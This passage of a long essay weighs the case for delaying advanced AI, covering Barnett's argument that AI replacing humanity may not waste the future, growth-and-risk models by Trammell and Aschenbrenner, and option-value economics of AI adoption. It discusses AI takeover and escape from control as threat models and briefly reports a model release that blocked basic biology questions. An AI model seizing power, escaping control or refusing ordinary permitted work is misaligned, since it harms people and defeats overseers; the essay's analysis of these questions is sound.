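This is partly because she doesn't expect it to cure cancer soon. An AI system can play unlimited games of chess against itself, and in mathematics and programming it can also try things freely and see what works. Cancer research depends on limited data from laboratory experiments and clinical trials, which take time however clever the researcher is, and no one may experiment freely on patients. Scientists also haven't yet made full use of existing AI, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The physician Emilia Javorsky makes a similar case in the Center for Humane Technology's podcast episode *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* (2026), arguing that companies are using a false promise to justify a dangerous race.

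Pierson would welcome more powerful AI if its only result were a cure for cancer. But she thinks its effects will be much broader, and that AI is moving too fast for anyone to make sure they are good. Her example is the release of Anthropic's model Fable 5. Anthropic feared that people would use the model to make biological weapons, so at first it blocked most basic questions about biology. This made Fable 5 less useful for cancer research than earlier, weaker models. Days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic shut it down entirely for a time.

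It is consistent to expect little of AI in medicine and fear much from it elsewhere, because a cure has to pass through years of trials and a cyberattack does not. If trials are why cures are slow, AI could become dangerous well before it saves many patients, and a delay would cause fewer deaths than accelerationists think. Pierson's essay shows that a person with much to gain from a cure can reasonably prefer to wait. It is not evidence of what other patients want, and someone who already has advanced cancer might well choose differently.

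### If AI takes humanity's place

Barnett argues that *Astronomical Waste* does not support delaying AI, even if we count future people. If an asteroid killed everyone, Earth might never again produce a civilisation that could settle space. An AI that killed everyone would presumably survive, and it might build its own civilisation and spread to other stars. He calls this a "catastrophe of replacement", a disaster for eight billion people that would not leave the future empty. He concludes that we should weigh those eight billion lives, not the 10²³ that might follow, against the people AI could save.

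This assumes that an AI civilisation would have some value. Barnett quotes Bostrom's phrase "a Disneyland without children", which describes a world of wonderful machines with nobody to enjoy them. In a fuller defence of his view, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett argues that AIs would probably be conscious. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a flatworm that lived over 530 million years ago. Consciousness may therefore have evolved more than once, which suggests that it is not a rare accident. Most theories also explain consciousness by how a brain processes information, and a computer might process information in the same way.

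Conscious AIs could still spend the future on things of little worth. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, whom Barnett quotes, thinks comparing them to companies might be as realistic as comparing them to our children. He imagines an "automated PepsiCo" spreading through the universe in pursuit of something like profit. Barnett replies that a being can get real satisfaction from an odd goal, as people do from luxury watches. He expects AIs to pick up many human ideas about what is valuable, because developers train them largely on human data. He also doubts that humans would do much better. Few people want to fill the universe with happy beings, and he expects those who control AI to use it mostly to make themselves richer.

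But a small minority of people who set out to create as many good lives as possible could achieve more than everyone else does by accident. An AI civilisation might contain such a minority too, and nobody has much evidence about whether humans or AIs would do more good.

Barnett has shown that, when applied to AI, the argument from future people needs the further premise that AIs would make worse use of the future than humans. Even a small difference could justify a long delay. If an AI future were worth 99% as much as a human one, replacement would lose only 1% of the value. In a billion-year future, reducing the risk by one percentage point would then justify a delay of 100,000 years instead of ten million. A ten-year delay would be too long only if the two futures differed in expected value by less than one part in a million.

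Barnett can answer that he doesn't know whether a human or an AI future would be better. If his best guess is that they are equally good, the far future gives no reason for delay, and if he thinks the AI future would be better, it gives a reason for haste. He accepts that a strict utilitarian might then prefer AIs to humans. He does not share that preference, because he thinks it would be terrible for the people alive at the time to die.

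He regards wanting to preserve the human species for its own sake as a prejudice in favour of our own kind. He says someone who wants this would delay a cure for ageing by a century, and let billions die, to lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Some people would accept that description. Others want their grandchildren to grow up, or the things they have worked for to continue, and it seems unfair to call that a prejudice in favour of our species.

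Barnett has a further objection, which would apply even if AIs were not conscious. He says supporters of delay must show that it would permanently change the far future rather than just postpone an AI takeover that was coming anyway. He doubts that anyone can predict so far ahead. Economists disagree about what a housing policy will do in twenty years, and nobody would start a ruinous war because of its supposed benefits over the next billion years.

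In the comments on the essay, Charlie Guthmann replied that how much we can foresee depends on what we are trying to predict. Someone who knew five million years ago that humans were coming could not have foreseen our history, but might have guessed that we would dominate and that there would be fewer chimpanzees. Extinction is also easier to reason about than housing. Ord points out that it could happen in our own time and that nobody could undo it, so we do not have to trace a long chain of causes to know that its effects would last.

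Barnett is right that a delay achieves little for the far future if AI replaces humanity soon afterwards anyway. But if people use the time to make AI safe, they keep a choice that extinction would take away, because they can still hand the universe over to AIs later if they decide AIs would make better use of it. The value of that choice depends on how well people would use it, and Barnett expects less of them than most supporters of delay do.

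## The case that standing still is itself dangerous

Delaying a technology preserves a society's choices only if the society survives the delay. Some countries already have nuclear weapons, and biologists can already make germs more dangerous. In *The economics of human extinction*, Andrew Leigh (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers altered the mousepox virus so that it was fully lethal in mice and vaccination no longer worked. Such dangers continue while a new technology waits for approval, so delaying one that would reduce them could make extinction more likely.

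In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford University, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee known for a long essay on superintelligence, make this argument mathematically. They object that economists who weigh growth against extinction usually treat stagnation as perfectly safe, which it isn't if any dangerous technology already exists. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer.

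Trammell and Aschenbrenner used to make a stronger claim. In an early version of the paper, Aschenbrenner (2020) wrote that even brief stagnation could greatly damage humanity's future. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) then argued that concern for survival should typically lead us to speed up technology. In the newest version, they look for the safest speed, which could in principle be slower than the current one.

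### Less time in danger

If we add up the hazard rate over all future years, we get the cumulative hazard, *X*. The chance that humanity survives is exp(−*X*).

Suppose civilisation faces a hazard of 0.2% a year for 100 years, until new technology makes it safe. The cumulative hazard is 0.002 × 100 = 0.2, and the chance of survival is exp(−0.2), or 82%. If people develop the same technology twice as fast, the danger lasts only 50 years. The cumulative hazard is then 0.1, and the chance of survival is 90%.

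Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that this works for any pattern of danger, provided that the hazard depends only on the level of technology. They add up the risk level by level instead of year by year:

*X* = ∫ (hazard at level *A*) × (time spent per unit of technology at level *A*) d*A*

Society still has to pass through every level, but if it moves twice as fast, it spends half as long at each, so the sum halves. Bostrom made this point informally in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Ord has made it since.

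The result holds even if progress makes the world more dangerous at first. Suppose the hazard is 0.1% a year now, rises to 0.3% after 50 years of progress, and falls to zero after 100. The chance of survival is again 82%. At double speed, the hazard rises after 25 years and falls to zero after 50. By year 50, the faster society has run a 10% risk of destroying itself, and the slower one only 5%. People alive then might well think the acceleration had been a mistake. But the faster society is now permanently safe, while the slower one still faces 50 years at 0.3%, so their overall chances of survival are 90% and 82% respectively.

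Someone who cares only about surviving the next 50 years should therefore prefer the slower society, and someone who cares about the distant future should prefer the faster one. In Bostrom's work it is the other way round: concern for people alive today favours speed, and concern for future people favours safety. (People alive today would of course gain other things from speed, such as cures.)

### Why a permanent halt ends in catastrophe

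If progress stops for good while the hazard is 0.2% a year, the chance of surviving is 37% over 500 years, 14% over 1,000 years and about one in 22,000 over 5,000 years. A lower hazard would only delay the catastrophe. As long as the hazard stays above some fixed level above zero, the cumulative hazard grows without limit and the chance of surviving for ever is zero.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard may have been much lower then, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear stand-offs of the twentieth century again. If such disasters happened often enough, one of those stand-offs would presumably end in catastrophe. Natural disasters are a much smaller worry. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural causes have less than a one in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any year.

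The proof is correct, but it applies to few real proposals. A society could stop inventing and still become safer, for example by dismantling its nuclear weapons. And most people who want to slow AI do not want to halt all technology forever. A temporary halt does limited damage in this model. Ten years at an annual hazard of 0.2% would lower the chance of survival in the first example from 82% to 80%.

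### Why a richer society might buy more safety

Nothing so far explains why the danger should ever fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that, without a reason to expect it to fall, anyone who speeds up technology for the sake of safety is acting on "blind hope". They expect it to fall because safety is a luxury, and people buy more of it as they get richer.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a government that decides how much consumption its people should give up for safety, by banning dangerous processes or paying for services such as pandemic detection. While people are poor, they badly need whatever else the money would buy, and the future they stand to lose is less prosperous, so the government gives up nothing and the danger grows with technology. Once people are rich, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so the government gives up more and more consumption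 for safety. Risk rises and then falls. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, and some have found it in pollution, which gets worse as a country industrialises and better once its people can afford clean air. Wildavsky also thought richer societies were safer, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner work out when the effect would be strong enough to save humanity.

In the 2024 version, the hazard is proportional to *A*^α × *x*^β, where *A* is the level of technology and *x* is the share of possible consumption that people keep rather than spend on safety. The exponent α measures how strongly technology raises the hazard, and β measures how strongly consuming a smaller share reduces it. If people hold their consumption constant and spend every gain from progress on safety, *x* falls in inverse proportion to *A*, and the hazard is proportional to *A*^(α − β). With α = 1 and β = 2, doubling the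 level of technology halves the hazard.

Humanity has a chance of lasting only if two conditions hold. First, β must be greater than α, because otherwise even spending every gain on safety would not lower the hazard. Second, when people's consumption doubles, an extra pound must become less than half as valuable to them. If its value falls more slowly than that, the government never spends enough on safety, and catastrophe is certain sooner or later. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite several economists' estimates that the value does fall this fast, but they have no comparable evidence that β exceeds α.

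They also simulate the model, with year 0 as 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and year 75 as the present. The hazard today is 0.1% a year, a figure they take from the economist Nicholas Stern, and it keeps rising until about year 100 before declining. In the simulation, humanity's chance of surviving from now on is about 65%. Advancing all technology by ten years today would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. They chose some of the settings to make the graph clear, so the simulation illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast.

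The mechanism does not support opposing regulation, since growth makes the world safer in this model largely because "it hastens the day when regulation is severe". Trammell and Aschenbrenner mention Andreessen's manifesto as a possible example of the view that society should never give up much consumption for safety, and say their paper offers no reason to accept that view.

### When moving faster does not help

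The danger in these models is a *state risk*, which builds up with the time spent at a given level of technology. Nuclear arsenals are an example, since countries might use them in any year they keep them. A *transition risk*, by contrast, comes from the step to a new technology. In slides for a conference in January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner gave the examples of a virology laboratory working at the frontier and an AI with unknown but immediate effects. Bostrom has compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, some of which may destroy the civilisation that draws them, and drawing faster does not make any of them safer.

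Suppose progress requires ten dangerous steps, each with a 2% chance of catastrophe. The chance of surviving all ten is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, whether they take 50 years or 100. A society that stops for good after five steps has a 90% chance. Going faster does harm if it makes each step riskier, perhaps because developers have less time to learn from one step before the next. In the last row of the table, each step carries a 1% risk at half speed, 2% at normal speed and 4% at double speed. The percentages in the table are chances of long-term survival.

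| Kind of risk | Half speed | Normal speed | Double speed | Permanent halt halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State risk of 0.2% a year, for 100 years at normal speed | 67% | 82% | 90% | 0% |
| Transition risk of 2% a step, at any speed | 82% | 82% | 82% | 90% |
| Transition risk that grows with speed | 90% | 82% | 66% | 90% |

In reality, humanity faces both kinds of risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that growth can then be too fast, but write that the safest rate stays above zero "as long as there is any state risk at all" (newest version, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy*, 2026).

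The safest speed may be above zero but still much slower than today's. Suppose that, at the present speed, humanity faces a state risk of 1% and a transition risk of 9% on its way to safety, and that the transition risk is proportional to speed. At a third of the present speed, the state risk triples to 3% and the transition risk falls to 3%. The total drops from about 10% to about 6%, the lowest total at any speed. If the two risks were swapped, the safest speed would be three times the present one.

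Good policy can make speed safer even when the risk is transitional. A programme that tests sewage for new diseases protects people from accidents at any number of laboratories, so it is better value when many experiments run at once. Protective equipment lacks this advantage because every laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their model exaggerates the benefit by treating all safety measures like the sewage tests.

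Speed can also do harm if safety improves with time rather than with technology. Diplomats may need ten years to negotiate a treaty, however fast laboratories work. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample to their own result, in which the hazard at time *t* is *A* ÷ (1 + *t*)² and technology grows as *A* = (1 + *t*)^*k*. The cumulative hazard is finite if *k* is below 1, so humanity may survive, but infinite if *k* is above 1, which makes catastrophe certain. With *k* = 0.5, the cumulative hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is 14%. If technology never advances (*k* = 0), the chance is 37%, so a permanent halt is the safest choice in this example.

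The main result also assumes that all technologies speed up or slow down together. Governments can often do better by choosing which ones to speed up and which to slow down. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves suggest that supporting vaccines while discouraging research that makes it easier to engineer pathogens may reduce the danger more than any change in the overall speed.

The proof doesn't cover a pause in AI alone, which would leave researchers free to work on vaccines, clean energy and everything else. Some readers have missed this limit. *AI acceleration*, a post about the 2024 version in the newsletter Faster, Please!, ends with the warning that slowing AI "may be the biggest risk of all". The proof doesn't show that such a pause is safe either. If AI would greatly speed up other research, slowing AI would slow much of that research too.

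### Whether a safe period is coming

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward* (2023), doubts that the danger will fall at all. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the present a "time of perils", a dangerous period that a civilisation either gets through or does not survive. Thorstad finds little argument for the idea that the danger will pass if we survive. People think the risk is high today because new technologies are so destructive. Future technologies will be more powerful still, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will keep rising.

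The case for speed, like Bostrom's case for very long delays, also depends on the safe period coming soon. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend with one who has the same chance on every day of this year. The first should do almost anything to survive until Monday, but the second will almost certainly die whatever she does and might do better to enjoy the time she has.

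Thorstad calls the argument from wealth one of the best for a safe period, but he objects to Aschenbrenner's 2020 version. In that model, the danger comes from consumption. This fits climate change, but the people who worry most about extinction fear AI and engineered diseases, which come from new technology. Spending more may also fail to make people safer. Protecting Earth from a large asteroid would require a way to deflect it, yet some of the people most worried about extinction oppose developing one because someone could use it to send an asteroid towards Earth. Finally, governments in the model spend the right amount on safety. Thorstad expects real governments to spend too little, since each country pays the full cost of its own efforts but gets only a fraction of the benefit.

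Trammell and Aschenbrenner rebuilt the model so that technology itself drives the danger, and they believe the new version withstands Thorstad's criticism. It does answer the first objection, but they assume that β exceeds α, which might not be true in the asteroid example.

They concede that real policy may be far from the best, but reply that slowing technology lowers total risk only if governments fail so badly, and for so long, that the failure outweighs the extra safety growth would bring. There are reasons to fear such a failure. Leigh points out that companies and states gain profits or military advantage from dangerous capabilities, while much of the benefit of safety work goes to their rivals and to future generations. Carl Shulman made a similar objection in 2019 in the comments on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the forum post that introduced Aschenbrenner's first draft.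 He argued that the danger comes mainly from competition and conflict. A country that fears conquest may build dangerous weapons however rich it is. President Trump's worry that China would catch up during a slowdown is a motive of this kind, and growing richer will not stop Americans from worrying about China.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner have another answer that doesn't depend on optimism about governments. If no safe period is coming, a catastrophe will happen eventually at any speed, so moving faster cannot make it more likely. That is true, but they acknowledge that moving faster can make it happen sooner. A society that stays at a hazard of 0.1% a year can expect to last another 1,000 years, but only 100 if it hurries to a level of technology with a permanent hazard of 1% a year.

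### Which kind of risk AI poses

AI poses both kinds of risk. The longer a capable model is in use, the more likely it is that at some point criminals will misuse it or it will act against its developers' intentions. Developers also take a risk whenever they train a stronger model, because nobody yet knows its properties. Gan (2026) notes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that slower development increases the first risk and leaves the second unchanged, while a pause stops the second only for as long as the pause lasts.

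If the danger lies mostly in the step to superintelligence, a pause helps only if people use it to make the step safer. Otherwise they face the same danger later, unless they decide never to take the step. In a comment on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a forum post, one reader suggested that stagnation might be better if the danger is low now but would peak very high. This is right, at least for a while. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, humanity would take about 105 years to accumulate as much risk as a single step with a 10% chance of catastrophe. Someone who cares about the next few generations could reasonably refuse the step. Over thousands of years, refusing would become the greater danger, unless people found another way to lower the hazard.

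If the danger comes mostly from having powerful AI in the world, the timing of a pause matters a great deal. A five-year pause adds about half a percentage point to the risk of catastrophe if AI at that level carries a hazard of 0.1% a year, and about five points if the hazard is 1%. The best time to pause would then be before AI becomes very dangerous, and the worst would be after it has become dangerous but before anyone has built defences.

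Superintelligence might also protect people from nuclear war and engineered diseases, in which case waiting for it prolongs those dangers. If they carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, a ten-year delay adds about one percentage point to the total risk. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* finds that a one-point reduction in risk is worth a delay of more than ten million years, but this figure leaves out any danger humanity faces while it waits. When waiting carries an annual risk *h*, the longest delay worth accepting for a reduction in risk of Δ*p* is about Δ*p* ÷ *h*, which is ten years here, however long the future might be. Barnett's trade of ten years for one percentage point would then bring no gain in survival, and people would also die waiting for cures.

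The limit is this short only if superintelligence would end all the other dangers as soon as it arrived. If it removed half of them, the limit would be 20 years. Even if it ended them all, a one-year delay would add only a tenth of a percentage point to the risk of extinction. If a year of safety research would reduce the risk from AI by more than that, the delay would still make extinction less likely.

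## What decision theory advises when both acting and waiting are irreversible

A delay can also give people time to learn how dangerous a technology is before they commit to it. Since the 1970s, economists have studied how much the chance to learn is worth when one of the choices is irreversible. Defenders of precaution often appeal to this work, but its implications are less clear when waiting also causes irreversible harm.

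### The value of keeping a choice open

The problem first arose over wild land. Suppose a company wants to dam a canyon. On present estimates the dam would pay for itself, but nobody knows how much people will value wild canyons in thirty years. The government can refuse now and still allow the dam later, but it cannot restore the canyon after the dam is built, even if people come to treasure what was lost.

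The economists Arrow and Fisher concluded in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that a project that irreversibly develops land must do better than break even on average. Leaving the land alone has extra value because it lets the government act on what it learns later. They called this *quasi-option value*. The French economist Claude Henry published much the same result that year.

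Quasi-option value requires an opportunity to gather new information. The OECD explains that uncertainty and irreversibility are not enough without one. Quasi-option value does not depend on a dislike of risk, so even a government that cared only about average outcomes would have a reason to wait.

Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed this information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. That is reasonable for a canyon, since people can find out how much they value it without building the dam. It is less reasonable for a drug whose rare side effects appear only after a million people have taken it.

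### A technology that might prove harmful

Suppose a new technology yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 10% chance that it is harmful, in which case it brings no benefit in the second period and causes a loss of 200. Nobody can withdraw it after launch. By the end of the first period, research will show whether it is harmful, even if nobody has used it.

Launching now is worth 10 + (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 200) = −1 on average. A government that waits gives up the first 10 but then launches the technology only if it is safe, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average.

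An analyst who overlooks the chance to learn by waiting would compare launching now only with never launching. At a 10% risk, this analyst would reject the technology for good and lose the 9 that waiting is worth. At an 8% risk, the analyst would launch, because launching is worth 10 + 9.2 − 16 = 3.2, although waiting is worth 9.2. Launching early gains 10 in the first period but risks a loss of 200 that waiting would avoid, so it is better than waiting only if the risk is below 5%.

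The advice changes if the government can recall the technology at the first sign of trouble. If recall limits the loss to 20, launching now is worth 10 + 9 − 2 = 17, which easily beats waiting.

The result also changes if the danger can be discovered only through use, because the government then learns nothing by waiting. If it waits, it can either launch in the second period without new information, which is worth 9 − 20 = −11, or never launch, which is worth 0. Never launching is slightly better than launching now, but only because the technology's expected harm exceeds its expected benefit.

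| How people find out about the danger | Can the government recall the technology? | Launch now | Best result from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research during the first period | No | −1 | 9 |
| Research during the first period | Yes | 17 | 9 |
| Only by using it | No | −1 | 0 (never launch) |
| Only by using it | Yes | 17 | 7 |

Most real research falls between these cases. Suppose a study never raises a false alarm but detects only some harmful technologies. If it detects 90% of them, waiting is worth 9 − 2 = 7. If it detects fewer than 55%, a clean result is too weak to justify a launch, and waiting is worth no more than never launching. A regulator who asks for another year of data should therefore be able to say what the data might show and how it would change the decision.

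### Why lost benefits earn no option value

These calculations already include everything people lose by waiting. Suppose the units are lives, so that ten people die in the first period because the government waits. Their deaths count in full but, as with the late therapy, the government keeps its later choices, whereas launching a technology that nobody can withdraw would reduce them. Quasi-option value measures this difference in choices, so it counts against launching, not waiting.

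Deaths from delay are permanent, but so are the 200 deaths the technology would cause if it is harmful, so permanence is not a reason to give deaths from delay extra weight. Doubling the weight of every death changes −1 to −2 and 9 to 18, and waiting is still better.

Accelerationists are right that a large enough benefit can justify acting before the evidence is available. If the technology saved 25 people in the first period instead of ten, launching now would be worth 25 + 9 − 20 = 14, and waiting would still be worth 9. But they would be wrong to treat the irreversible losses on the two sides as cancelling out and compare only expected deaths under "launch" and "don't launch", because that comparison omits the option of launching later with better information.

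An opportunity that lapses is an exception, because delay then removes a choice. If waiting carried a 20% chance of losing the technology for good, waiting would be worth 7.2 instead of 9.

### When the precaution is hard to reverse

Opponents of precaution have a stronger argument when the precaution itself requires a commitment. In *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, Kolstad (1996) considers pollutants that build up over time, such as greenhouse gases. A government that is unsure how harmful they are may want to cut emissions today in case the damage proves permanent. It may also want to buy less pollution-control equipment, because it cannot recover the money if the equipment proves unnecessary.

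*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) says that the two irreversibilities, unrecoverable spending on precautions and irreparable damage, "work in opposite directions". Ordinary cost-benefit analysis ignores both. It is biased towards precaution because it leaves out the value of waiting before spending, and against precaution because it leaves out the value of preventing the damage. Pindyck reports Kolstad's earlier finding that faster learning is a reason to pollute less at first if the government can recover the cost of its precautions. If some of the cost is unrecoverable, the effect could go either way.

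Pindyck then models a government deciding when to pay an unrecoverable cost to end emissions of a pollutant. The harm done by each unit of pollution drifts up and down unpredictably. Ordinary analysis would end emissions as soon as the harm avoided was worth the cost. In Pindyck's model, the harm has to exceed that level by a factor of γ ÷ (γ − 1). If the harm has no upward or downward trend, then

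γ = ½ + √(¼ + 2*r* ÷ σ²)

where *r* is the discount rate and σ is the volatility of the harm. With a discount rate of 4% and a volatility of 20% a year, γ is 2, so the harm must be twice as large as ordinary analysis requires. At a volatility of 40%, it must be almost four times as large. Greater uncertainty is a reason to postpone precaution in this model, while the drafters of the Rio Declaration did not want governments to use uncertainty that way.

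Sims reports in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* that, in studies of pollution, unrecoverable costs often have a larger effect than permanent damage. Applying this finding to extinction would be rash, because the permanent damage would be far greater than the price of any equipment.

Pindyck counts spending spread over many years as an unrecoverable cost of this kind, but only because adopting the policy commits society to all of it. A government that pauses a technology for a year and then decides again loses that year's benefits without committing itself to losing the next year's. A government that demolishes its nuclear reactors commits itself to losing much more. The theory therefore gives a reason to prefer precautions that are easy to end.

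Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, applies the theory to regulation. When regulators do not know how large or likely an irreversible harm is, he advises them to buy an "option" to prevent it later. He also proposes a separate principle of special precautions against catastrophic worst cases. But he points out that regulators face irreversible losses on both sides, and this applies here because what they give up for the option may itself include irreversible losses. In the first version of the two-period example, taking the option means giving up the 10 that people would have gained in the first period to avoid an expected loss of 20. That is worthwhile, but it would not be if people had to give up 25.

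### Benefits that last after a recall

Justus Wesseler, an agricultural economist, treats irreversible benefits as a separate category in his work on transgenic crops, which carry genes inserted from another organism. A crop that resists insects may let farmers spray less insecticide, which can prevent lasting harm to their health and to wildlife. People keep that benefit even if a government later withdraws the crop. The extra income from the crop is reversible because it ends when farmers stop growing it.

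Wesseler asks how large the irreversible costs of a crop could be before a government should postpone its release. If *W* is the value of its reversible net benefits, *R* is the value of its irreversible benefits and *h* is a factor greater than one, like Pindyck's γ ÷ (γ − 1), the largest tolerable irreversible cost is

*I* = *R* + *W* ÷ *h*

Suppose the reversible benefits are worth 100, the irreversible benefits are worth 20, and *h* is 2. The government should then release the crop now if its irreversible costs are below 20 + 100/2 = 70. Under ordinary analysis, the limit would be 120.

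Reversible benefits count for less in this formula because they are uncertain, and the government can wait to see whether they hold up. Irreversible benefits count in full, with the same weight as irreversible harms of the same size. A life saved by an early launch is an irreversible benefit, since recalling the drug later would not undo it. Wesseler's approach therefore gives opponents of delay a good reply to anyone who counts irreversible harms but overlooks irreversible benefits.

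### When learning comes with time

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply these ideas to AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. They imagine an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some of the industries that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it became clear that students were learning less.

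In this model, each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming, and they learn at the same rate no matter how few industries use the technology. The best policy is to adopt it slowly at first, starting where it could do the least damage, and to speed up later.

In a numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman put the initial chance of a disaster at 20%. If one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half the industries using the technology then cannot switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance that one is coming falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. With the old technology improving at 2% a year, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new one improves at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves at 3.8%. (The faster-improving technology begins to spread sooner but takes longer to reach every industry.)

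Acemoglu and Lensman reach the counterintuitive result that a better technology should be adopted more slowly. This is partly because they assume that its potential damage grows with its usefulness, and partly because a short delay gives up only a small part of a benefit that will keep growing for a very long time. If the damage is smaller than the value of what the technology produces, the result reverses and faster improvement favours faster adoption.

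Even a short delay matters to a patient who dies during it, though it may matter little to an economy. The model adds up output and damage over time but leaves out deaths caused by waiting. Waiting also sacrifices little in the numerical example because the new technology starts out no better than the old and, in the slower-growing case, is only 13% better after 20 years. If it could cure diseases from the start, adopting it sooner would be justified at the same risk of disaster.

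### When learning comes from use

The advice can change if people have to use AI to discover its harms. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, considers a government that chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it. Gans contrasts this "learning by doing" with the "lab learning" that Acemoglu and Lensman assume.

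Suppose AI yields 10 in each period but does 100 of damage in each period if it is harmful, and there is a 15% chance that it is. If there is only one period, the government should refuse it, because the expected value is 10 − 15 = −5. If there are two periods and the government can reverse adoption, however, it should adopt AI everywhere in the first. It loses 5 on average in that period, but then it knows whether to continue, and there is an 85% chance of gaining 10 in the second. Ignoring discounting, the expected total is −5 + 8.5 = 3.5.

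If adoption is irreversible, the effect of learning depends on how risky AI looked at first. At an 8% risk, a government that cannot learn would adopt AI throughout the economy, since 10 is more than 8. If it can learn from use, it should start with about 64% of the economy and expand if no harm appears. At an 11% risk, a government that cannot learn would refuse AI altogether, but one that can learn should start with about 45%. The table shows how learning changes the best rate of adoption in the first period.

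| | People learn by using AI | People learn without using it |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption is reversible | Faster | No change |
| Adoption is irreversible | Slower if AI already looked worthwhile, but may be faster if it did not | Slower if AI already looked worthwhile, otherwise no change |

Gans thinks lab learning works well for products that behave the same way in tests as in ordinary life, such as many drugs and building materials. It works less well when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. A short classroom trial might show that AI makes assessment harder and discourages students, but be too short to reveal the personal teaching it could offer them over several years. A social media algorithm might look harmless in a test and still change how millions of people behave.

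People can learn by trial and error only if they survive the first harms. That is plausible for cheating in schools or false news, but much less plausible for an AI that escapes human control, where the first clear evidence might come too late. Recall also depends on how developers release a model. Anthropic could shut down Fable 5 because it ran on computers the company controlled, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

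A pause in training stronger models also limits what researchers can learn in a laboratory, because they can study only the models that already exist.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning. In its model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back down. The company learns some things by scaling up and others by letting time pass. Some side effects become visible only after the technology has been in wide use for long enough.

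The company may know more than the regulator, but it is more willing to take risks than society would be, because it gets more of the gains if the technology turns out well or bears less of the harm if it turns out badly. The regulator must choose a rule without knowing what the company knows or how far the company's interests differ from society's.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy gives the regulator a better worst-case outcome than an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how far the company may scale up by each date, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, and the company may go more slowly. If a company with so much to gain still holds back, its reasons are probably good ones for society too. This restraint preserves the option of halting later, which society would lose if the company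 scaled up as fast as possible.

A regulator can promise a strict rule and later have reasons to abandon it. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, among the rules with the best worst-case guarantee, only the adaptive speed limit is one the regulator would still want to follow at every later date, whatever the company had done by then.

The model supports slower adoption than the company would choose, but the regulator can raise the cap quickly if it has good evidence. The main harm is to people who would benefit from a technology that the company knows is safe, because they have to wait until the regulator can see evidence of its safety. The model also includes only one company, so it does not cover what a government should do if a foreign rival ignores the cap.

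Besides learning about a danger, people can use a delay to reduce it, for example by developing vaccines or methods of controlling AI. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their result still holds when this is possible. But regulators have to write the rules before anyone knows how much protection a given amount of research will produce. Gan makes this the central uncertainty in a model of AI development. If safety research is productive, a short delay may greatly reduce the danger, but if it is not, the same reduction could take years.

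Acemoglu and Lensman, Gans, and Koh and Sanguanmoo all assume that a society that waits loses only the technology's benefits. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's work on growth shows why this assumption matters. Suppose that, in the first version of the two-period example, society also faces a 6% chance of a separate disaster during the first period. The disaster would cause a loss of 200, and launching the technology would prevent it. Waiting then carries an additional expected loss of 12 (6% of 200), which reduces its value from 9 to −3. Launching now is worth −1, so it becomes the better choice even though nobody can withdraw the technology.

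## What delayed medicines, vaccines and crops have cost

Past delays in medicine and farming give some idea of how much people lose when a government waits for better information. But nobody can observe what would have happened without the delay, so every estimate depends on a comparison with something else, such as an earlier period, another country, or districts that did not have to wait.

### New drugs after 1962

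Around 1960 the sedative thalidomide caused severe deformities in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Few American babies were affected, because an examiner at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had withheld approval while she asked for more data. Congress responded in 1962 with a stricter law, which required companies to prove that a new drug was both safe and effective.

In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman published a study comparing the years before and after this law. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a review by critics of the agency, calls it the first serious cost-benefit study of the FDA. According to Peltzman's figures, reproduced in teaching notes from Stanford University, companies introduced an average of 42 new chemical entities (drugs with an active ingredient nobody had sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

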